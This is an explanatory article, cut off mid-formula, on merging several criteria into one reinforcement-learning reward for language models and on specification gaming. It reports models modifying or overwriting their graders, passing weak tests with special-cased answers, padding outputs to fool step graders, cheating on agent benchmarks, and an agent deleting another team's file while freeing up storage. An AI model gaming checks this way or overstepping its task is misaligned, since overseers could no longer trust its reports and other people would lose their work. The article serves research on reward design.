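# Combining several criteria into one reward in reinforcement learning, and how well it resists specification gaming

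## How a reward shapes a model's behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, something grades it, and training makes highly graded outputs more likely. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use this method after a model has learned to imitate a lot of human writing. It suits tasks where nobody can write the exact answer in advance, but a person or a program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

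The training algorithm needs that grade as a single number, the reward. But developers usually want more than one thing from an answer. A reply to a medical question, for example, should be correct, name the warning signs, and be reasonably short. So they score each of these criteria separately and then merge the scores. The merging rule matters because training reinforces any behaviour the model finds that earns a high reward, including behaviour the developers didn't intend.

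### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. In each round of training, the system draws a prompt from a collection and samples one or more responses from the policy. A grader gives each response a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-reward responses more probable. The process then repeats with the updated policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the reward is zero for every token (a word or piece of a word) until the response ends, and the whole text then receives a single number. That number does not show which sentence earned the reward.

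Much current work runs the loop with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Each response then gets an advantage:

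Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the policy produces four responses. One gives the correct answer, 408, and earns a reward of 1; the other three are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. (Code that divides by n − 1 for the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5.) The update raises the probability of every token in the correct response and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others. It uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing that ratio.

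Because the advantage is relative, training reinforces a mediocre response in a bad group and suppresses the same response in a good one. The division also removes the scale of the rewards, so a group scored 0.2, 0, 0, 0 yields the same advantages as the group scored 1, 0, 0, 0. When all four responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in that case, as *OR Else* (2026) does, or they discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

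Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each question gets. With pass-or-fail rewards and a share p of the group correct, a correct response gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). In a group of 16, that is 1 when eight answers are correct and 3.87 when only one is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division therefore favours questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division and uses the plain difference from the mean. The drawback, according to the book, is that this gives less weight to hard questions with a rare success, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

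Developers repeat this simple loop many times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step. The model's first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During that training, DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions, only the reward.

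### The charge for moving away

Many versions of the loop include a second term, the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are the same. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning began, and subtract a multiple of the policy's divergence from that copy from the reward. The policy can still change, but the change has to raise the reward enough to offset the penalty. The penalty is largest for text that the frozen copy would almost never have written.

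The penalty exists because graders make mistakes, and they tend to make more on text unlike what they were built for. Keeping the policy close to the starting model makes the grader more likely to be right. The use of the penalty varies considerably. *DeepSeekMath* set the multiplier at 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek chose 0.001 and replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference point moved during training. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Both train against a program that checks answers, so drift may be less of a concern. The penalised problem also has an exact mathematical solution, which has implications for how varied the model's writing remains.

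### Where the scores come from

Yang and colleagues sort rewards by their source into fixed rules, learned models, and language models acting as judges.

A verifier applies fixed rules to compare the final answer with a known one or to run a program against a set of tests. Verifiers are consistent and take little compute, but they cover only tasks with a checkable result and usually check only that result.

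For open-ended writing, developers can train a reward model on comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two responses, and a network learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that annotators prefer response a to response b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), where r_a and r_b are the responses' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if a scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Language models can also serve as annotators. DeepSeek trained the reward model for R1's helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons made by another of its language models. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards for general tasks only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

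The newest of these sources is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medicine and science, another language model used reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions without a single right answer, and they let people read and dispute the standard of quality.

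### From several scores to one number

Whatever the source, a response scored on K criteria arrives with K numbers, and GRPO needs one. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write the general case as

R = f(r₁, …, r_K)

where f is the aggregation rule. In principle f could be anything: the lowest score, the product, a requirement that certain scores all reach a threshold. Usually it is a weighted sum,

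R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

and when the weights add up to one, R is a weighted average. Return to the multiplication question, and suppose that the developers now also want short answers. They give correctness a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2, and the policy happens to produce one response of every kind.

| Response | Correct | Brief | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.21 |
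| Right but long | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.21 |

The developers would have wanted this ranking. With equal weights, the two middle responses would tie at 0.5, and both would get an advantage of zero.

Real systems combine criteria in much the same way. R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to a score for correctness and a score for putting the reasoning between the required tags. When a later version mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a third term, the proportion of words in the target language. This made the output more readable, and DeepSeek accepted a slight drop in performance. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, weights a final-answer check by α and a rubric score by 1 − α, and vetoes responses that fall into a listed pitfall. Rubrics may also list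 faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give each fault a negative weight and credit the response when the fault is absent. They then divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values to keep the reward between 0 and 1.

### When the reward and the goal come apart

Developers care about the true reward, meaning the quality of the response by their own standards, but training cannot measure that directly, so it maximises a proxy reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the proxy as a lossy compression of the goal, in which many different responses get the same score. For example, a grader that reads only the last line may give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated one, and the fabricated one is easier to write.

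Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Most of the technical literature calls it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy can be gamed if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

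A proxy reward can be gamed if one policy beats another on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, although the owner would score it 1 to 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the kitchen is still missing. An incomplete list of criteria can therefore be safe, depending on what it omits. But Skalse and colleagues proved that when every randomised policy is allowed, any proxy can be gamed unless it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

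OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the trained boat found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race. DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to a shaping reward, meaning points given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Here those points changed which behaviour scored best.

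The definition by Skalse and colleagues is strict, since one pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order is enough. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, under which reward hacking occurs when the policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. The two definitions can classify an ordinary training run differently. For example, a model's true reward may rise for a while and then fall by half of that gain as the proxy keeps rising. This counts as gaming under the first definition, because the final version scores higher than the best version on the proxy but lower on the true reward, though not under the second, because the true reward is still higher than at the start.

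### The rise and the fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when policies are optimised against learned reward models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

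The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, levelled off, and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the data behind it. (The form fails very close to d = 0, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.) A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The curve returns to zero, the quality of the untrained policy, at e times that distance, or roughly 2.7 times as far out.

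Gao and colleagues show that, in the cases they analyse, simple independent noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. With such noise, the highest-scoring response owes some of its score to luck, so its true quality is lower than its score suggests. An actual decline requires a worse kind of error, such as regions of text where the proxy is systematically wrong and towards which optimisation pushes the policy.

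Gao and colleagues also tested some natural remedies. More comparison data gave better gold scores and less decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy was no more prone to overoptimisation. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence. Its effect on that score resembled stopping the run early, though they suspect this result is sensitive to the training settings.

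The experiment is clean because the gold model's scores are the true reward by construction. For the same reason, it can't show where the peak would fall with human judges. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how far a policy can safely move given the data behind its proxy, which earlier work had left unsettled. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Past K ≈ log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a loss. Doubling the useful budget therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

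Learned reward models were the usual target in 2022, but rubrics have since partly replaced them. Mahmoud and colleagues find the same rise and fall when a judge scores responses against a rubric, as does *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

### Three design choices

Building a reward from several criteria requires deciding how finely to score each one, how many to include, and how to merge the scores. R1-Zero's correctness check allows only 0 or 1, while the language term that DeepSeek added later can take any value in between. R1-Zero had two criteria, and a rubric may have twenty. To merge the scores, almost everyone starts with a weighted sum.

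These choices are easy to confuse. Averaging a rubric of twenty yes-or-no items gives a score with many possible values, so it looks finely graded even though each item has only two. A single learned reward model gives a finely graded score without merging anything. An experimenter who replaces a pass-or-fail check with an averaged rubric changes the number of criteria, the merging rule and usually the grader at the same time, so any of these could cause a difference in the outcome.

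## Pass-or-fail rewards and how they are gamed

The simplest reward has one criterion and is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. In mathematics, a verifier compares the final answer with the known correct answer. In programming, it runs unit tests, which compare the code's output on chosen inputs with the expected results.

A pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for style or near misses. A wrong answer with tidy headings and three correct intermediate steps gets the same 0 as gibberish. The policy's average reward is the share of its responses that pass, so it can raise that average only by passing more often. If the check is accurate and covers everything the developers care about, the proxy reward and the true reward are the same.

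A small experiment shows what can happen when the reward checks too little. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer between tags. In one run, the reward checked only for the tags. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 0.967 within 20 steps and finished at 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. A second run rewarded only the right answer. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, but format compliance fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A third run gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and format 0.3, and both improved, accuracy to 0.325 and format compliance to 0.838. Each run used one random seed and 50 evaluation problems, so the modest accuracy gains could be noise, though the large drop in accuracy in the first run is less likely to be.

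### When success is rare

GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ. If each response passes with probability p, a group of G responses contains at least one pass with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, chance of containing at least one success. The remaining groups contain only failures, so the policy learns nothing from them. It takes 69 responses to have an even chance of seeing one success, and 299 to have a 95% chance. The same problem occurs at a 99% success rate, where about 92% of groups contain only passes. At 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both passes and failures. Discarding the uniform groups keeps them out of the update, but the computing power used to generate them is still wasted.

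Shortcuts also have an advantage when honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose the policy tries a shortcut 5% of the time, and the shortcut always passes. Its other attempts are honest and succeed 1% of the time. A group of eight responses then has about a 34% chance of containing a shortcut pass and about a 7% chance of containing an honest pass. The overall average reward is about 0.06, but honest attempts average only 0.01, so training on average makes them less likely. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the shortcut would have a much smaller advantage.

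*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Wu and Tang let a policy modify the program that graded it. The policy's early attempts to cheat failed and it moved away from cheating, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems.

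The policy still has to happen to find the shortcut. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models a test program that the models could overwrite. Only two learned to overwrite it through reinforcement learning alone, and the true performance of those two models stalled. The researchers also primed six models with worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six models began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

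### Checks that pass wrong answers

Verifiers sometimes pass wrong responses and sometimes fail correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors of mathematical answer checkers are mostly failed correct answers. At least 99% of the answers they pass are right, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Some of these rejections happen because a text comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Loosening the check can make a verifier pass wrong responses instead. In the small experiment with tags, a checker that looked for the right number anywhere in the response passed 192 of 500 responses, 57 of them wrongly.

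Unit tests more often pass wrong work, because a few inputs can't cover everything a program might do. Rajan's audit sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and for 28.5% of them an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. Tests written by models can have gaps too. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which describes training a model to repair software and write tests, reports that some test patches earned reward during training even though they missed required behaviour. As a result, the test-writing score improved more than the model's actual test writing did.

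A test can also be too strict. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a command-line tool whose help text omitted one option. A patch that added the option to the text fixed the reported problem but scored 0, because the test also required an internal function to return the text instead of printing it.

A short calculation shows why the error rate alone says little about the damage. Write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong responses that pass and ρ⁻ for the share of correct responses that fail. The expected reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong response and 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct one, so the gap between them is

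J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If the verifier's errors are random, learning continues in the right direction as long as J is above zero, only more slowly. For example, if a policy solves 1% of problems and the verifier passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 83% of the rewarded responses are wrong. But J is still 0.95, the pass rate for correct answers (100%) minus the pass rate for wrong ones (5%). Over many updates, the random rewards don't favour any particular mistake.

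According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues tested a much noisier reward by reversing it on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with only 30% reversed. Results on this benchmark need some caution, because in another study completely random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. That model could reconstruct more than half of the benchmark's problems from their opening portions, so training may have drawn out what it had already memorised. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gain. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

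Errors with a recognisable trigger are much more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines these systematic errors in controlled experiments. When the verifier passed any response containing the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When it passed any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small. The damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the policy produced the trigger before training.

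Triggers like these also appear without anyone planting them, particularly when the judge is a language model. On MATH-500, one such judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker passed none. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that tended to approve stock opening phrases. By the end, 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

### A direct test with flawed unit tests

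Most of these experiments planted the error or used a judge with an obvious weakness. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what false passes from ordinary unit tests do during training. Zhang registered the design and main predictions in advance, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks, with 400 GRPO steps and five random seeds per condition. The two conditions differed only in their tests. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

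The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On held-out tasks, where the larger test suite scored both conditions, they finished 0.20 points behind, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. Both conditions improved on the starting model. The weak original tests had inflated the reward without measurably harming the policy's average ability.

The false passes made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass failed the larger suite, so all the positive advantage went to those programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. The others included correct programs that the extra tests had wrongly rejected.

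In Zhang's experiments, the policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and the share of false passes did not grow with training. All 55 wrong programs from the largest persistent source of false passes were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. Real and false passes in the same group also receive equal advantages, so the update doesn't favour either. The share did not grow in two other model families either. But all three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models, or models trained for much longer, might learn tricks that these did not.

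The experiment also produced a way to predict false rewards before training with little compute. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. These counts predicted which tasks would later produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of rewarded responses were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

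Developers can repair weak tests by adding more, but new tests can reject good programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) therefore limits how many known-correct solutions the new tests may reject. For one problem, new tests removed many false passes while rejecting almost no correct solutions. For another, they cut the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions by 7.33 percentage points, and inspection showed that the rejected solutions had real bugs. For a third, the new inputs took so long to process that most correct solutions timed out.

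Other repairs also have drawbacks. Gupta and Joshi report that adding a model-based check after a rule-based one improved results by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. In the experiments with planted triggers, preventing collapse required a perfectly accurate verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A verifier can check every final answer correctly and still reward bad work. For example, if a sorting task has three test inputs, one function might use a working algorithm while another just matches those inputs to stored answers. Both pass, and if they are in the same group, they receive the same positive advantage.

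Lucky guesses can also earn many passes. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random will have at least one correct response in about 90% of groups of eight. If two of the eight are correct, each of those two gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the update raises the probability of every token in them, including the nonsense before the answer. Across many questions most of this cancels out, because the same nonsense also precedes wrong guesses. But training still reinforces any habit that beats chance, such as choosing the longest option if the people who wrote the questions tended to make the correct one longest.

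Gupta and Joshi describe a clear case of special-casing that Helff and colleagues found in logic puzzles. The task was to infer a general rule from examples, but the verifier tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels case by case. One did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles, and its proxy and true rewards diverged from about step 250. Helff and colleagues closed this loophole by also testing answers on structurally identical versions of the puzzles, where a memorised list fails. This fix requires generating such versions, which is easier for logic puzzles than for most tasks.

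Developers can train a process reward model to grade each step of the reasoning. This seems like the more general solution, but it reintroduces a learned grader that the policy can exploit. In one surveyed experiment, 43% of the reward gained by training against such a model disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses.

### The incentive to guess

A pass-or-fail reward also does not reward the policy for admitting uncertainty. If its best answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns an average reward of q, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever q is above zero, even at 1%, and the reward is the same whether the policy states the guess tentatively or as established fact.

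Scoring wrong answers −1 doesn't change this if "I don't know" also scores −1. Because GRPO's advantages are relative, rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same ones as 1 and 0. Abstaining has to score higher than being wrong. With 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong one, answering pays only if

q − c(1 − q) > 0, or q > c / (1 + c)

The policy should answer if its chance of being right is above 50% when c is 1, or above 75% when c is 3. Although this reward has three values, it does not depend on how confident an answer sounds. Adding a calibration term, which compares stated confidence with the outcome, can correct that.

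### Cheating outside the training task

Gaming a test during training can also affect behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told models about ways to bypass tests, then trained them on real programming tasks from the company. The models learned to cheat on the tests and afterwards also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom report partly reproducing this effect outside Anthropic in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

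Models now in use still cheat, at very different rates. One benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*; the others come from the tracker's main page.

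| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. Faisal reports one of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The tests also cover more than tricking a scorer. In one run, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Because Gray Swan tests finished models, its figures can't show how much of the cheating comes from pass-or-fail rewards in training.

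Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task and the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Strict warnings reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated.

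### Protection against rewarding failure

Despite these weaknesses, a pass-or-fail reward used alone completely prevents one kind of gaming, because a response that fails the check can't earn anything for its other qualities. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong, and one is also short and well formatted. Every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0, and training doesn't reinforce the short, well-formatted response. The same lack of signal that slows learning on hard questions is useful here. If the reward also gives credit for brevity or format, the rewards within the group differ, and the best-looking wrong answer can receive a positive advantage.

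A pass-or-fail reward gives the same score of 1 to an honest solution, a lucky guess and a program written around the tests. A verifier that is accurate before training may also become less accurate during it, because the policy's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. They recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

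## Graded scores and the small differences they reward

A graded score can tell failed attempts apart, which a pass-or-fail check can't. Suppose four responses all get 17 × 24 wrong. A grader that reads the working gives 0.9 to a sound method with a slip in the last line, 0.8 to a sound method with an earlier slip, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two guesses. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about +1.13, +0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. Training then reinforces the sound method, even though none of the responses reached the correct answer, 408.

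GRPO does the same with meaningless differences. Suppose the next four responses are all correct and equally good, and the grader scores them 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, because they don't depend on the scale of the rewards. As with a verifier's errors, this does harm when the extra hundredth is tied to a habit, such as a polite opening, rather than random. A pass-or-fail check would have given all four responses a 1 and left the policy unchanged.

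### Equally good answers with unequal scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this fault oversensitivity: giving different scores to equally good responses. They assume that the responses to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality levels, u, and they measure a reward model in two ways. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two responses scores higher by more than a tolerance ε:

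D(ε) = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε | u(a) > u(b) )

Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses score within ε of each other:

Spec(ε) = 1 − P( |r(a) − r(b)| > ε | u(a) = u(b) )

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several right answers. These are some of the scores from a popular reward model, Skywork V1:

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Score |
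|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, but their scores differ by 6.5 points. Farah, a correct answer, scores lower than Sock, a wrong one. With a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt is 83.3% and its specificity is 25%.

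Standard benchmarks mostly miss the problem because they compare a better response with a worse one. The leading reward models match the labelled preferences 94% of the time on one such benchmark, RewardBench, and 84% on its successor. Viswanathan and colleagues tested four popular reward models on the successor's small set of prompts with several acceptable answers. They found discriminative ability between 93.3% and 99.2%, but specificity between 35.4% and 45.2%. They counted all the wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, which may slightly understate specificity.

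A more accurate ranking would not cure it. Write the score as

r(y) = s·u(y) + d + η(y), with |η(y)| < s/2

where s is the gap between neighbouring quality levels, d is a constant, and η is the part of the score that has nothing to do with quality. Let s be 10, and suppose bad responses score between −5 and 5 and good ones between 5 and 15. Every good response outscores every bad one, so the ranking is perfect. But two equally good responses can still score 6 and 14, and a policy can learn whatever separates them.

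If η is uniformly distributed over its range and ε is measured in units of s, then for neighbouring levels the discriminative ability is D = 1 − ε²/2 and the specificity is Spec = ε(2 − ε). A tolerance of ε = 0.1 gives a discriminative ability of 99.5% and a specificity of 19%. Widening the tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, and their average never exceeds 5/6. A single threshold at a score of 5, with a reward of 1 above it and 0 below, brings both to 100%. This result assumes that there are two quality levels and that the right threshold is known, which it isn't in real training.

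### Merging scores that are too close to separate

Viswanathan and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate which scores really differ. They run the reward model four times on the same response, randomly switching off 2% of its internal units each time. The spread of the four scores indicates how uncertain the scoring is. They use these spreads to calculate the probability that two responses' scores lie within a chosen margin of each other. They put responses in one cluster only if every pair is likely enough to be that close, then give each cluster a whole-number reward based on its rank.

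The method requires no retraining of the reward model, but it lengthens policy training by about 15%. It also needs tuning, which the researchers did separately for each reward model, using 13 handwritten prompts. For a model called GRM, clustering raised specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but cut discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%. For Skywork V1, specificity rose less, from 42.4% to 52.5%, and discriminative ability fell by less than two points. Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering them brought no improvement.

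They then tested whether a policy would exploit a small irrelevant preference. Most of their comparison data paired a response that followed the instructions with one that didn't. The rest paired two equally correct responses and preferred the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained one reward model on a 90–10 mixture of these pairs and another on an 80–20 mixture, then optimised policies against each model.

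With the 80–20 mixture and raw scores, the policy learned to follow instructions and then began to hedge. Asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, it soon added "possibly a nightclub", and by step 112 it was inserting "possibly" where it made no sense. Its task performance fell as the hedging increased. With clustered scores, the policy settled on a plain answer by step 64 and kept it. With the 90–10 mixture, raw scores still caused performance to decline, but by less. Clipping the extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well for the 90–10 mixture but failed badly for the 80–20 one.

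The last experiment used the four popular reward models as they were. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against each one, with and without clustering, at two strengths of KL penalty, and tested the policies on three benchmarks. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14.

The 14 include some large swings, because each figure averages only three runs. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average score on the MATH benchmark was 51.6% without clustering and 33.4% with it, where one run had collapsed. Some of the 10 wins are also modest in absolute terms. With GRM and the weaker penalty, clustering raised the MATH score from 39.5% to 45.9%, still below the model's 47.2% before any of this training. All the results come from one base model and one training algorithm. Clustering also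 erases some real differences in quality, and the researchers warn that it may slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach.

Coarser rewards also helped on a very different task, training a companion chatbot to respond with empathy. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply was better than a reference answer. One version used that probability as the reward, and the other gave a yes-or-no reward for beating the reference. The policy gamed the reward by writing longer and longer replies, because the preferred answers in the reward model's training data were usually the longer ones. The yes-or-no version delayed the start of this gaming. Comparing replies with a reference answer, instead of scoring them alone, also delayed it, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Both changes only delayed the gaming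 because neither removed the bias towards length.

### Partial credit for steps

In mathematics, a graded score often comes from grading each step of a solution. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge each step and then give an overall verdict. It used this model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward formulas, and the policy exploited a different weakness in almost every one.

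The simplest formula gave a reward of 1 if the verdict was "correct" and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The grader judged the added problem and passed the whole response. With the two graders that checked steps, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. This exploit did not depend on partial credit. The researchers blocked it by setting the reward to 0 unless the response had exactly one marked answer and no text after it.

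The next formula added partial credit:

R = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

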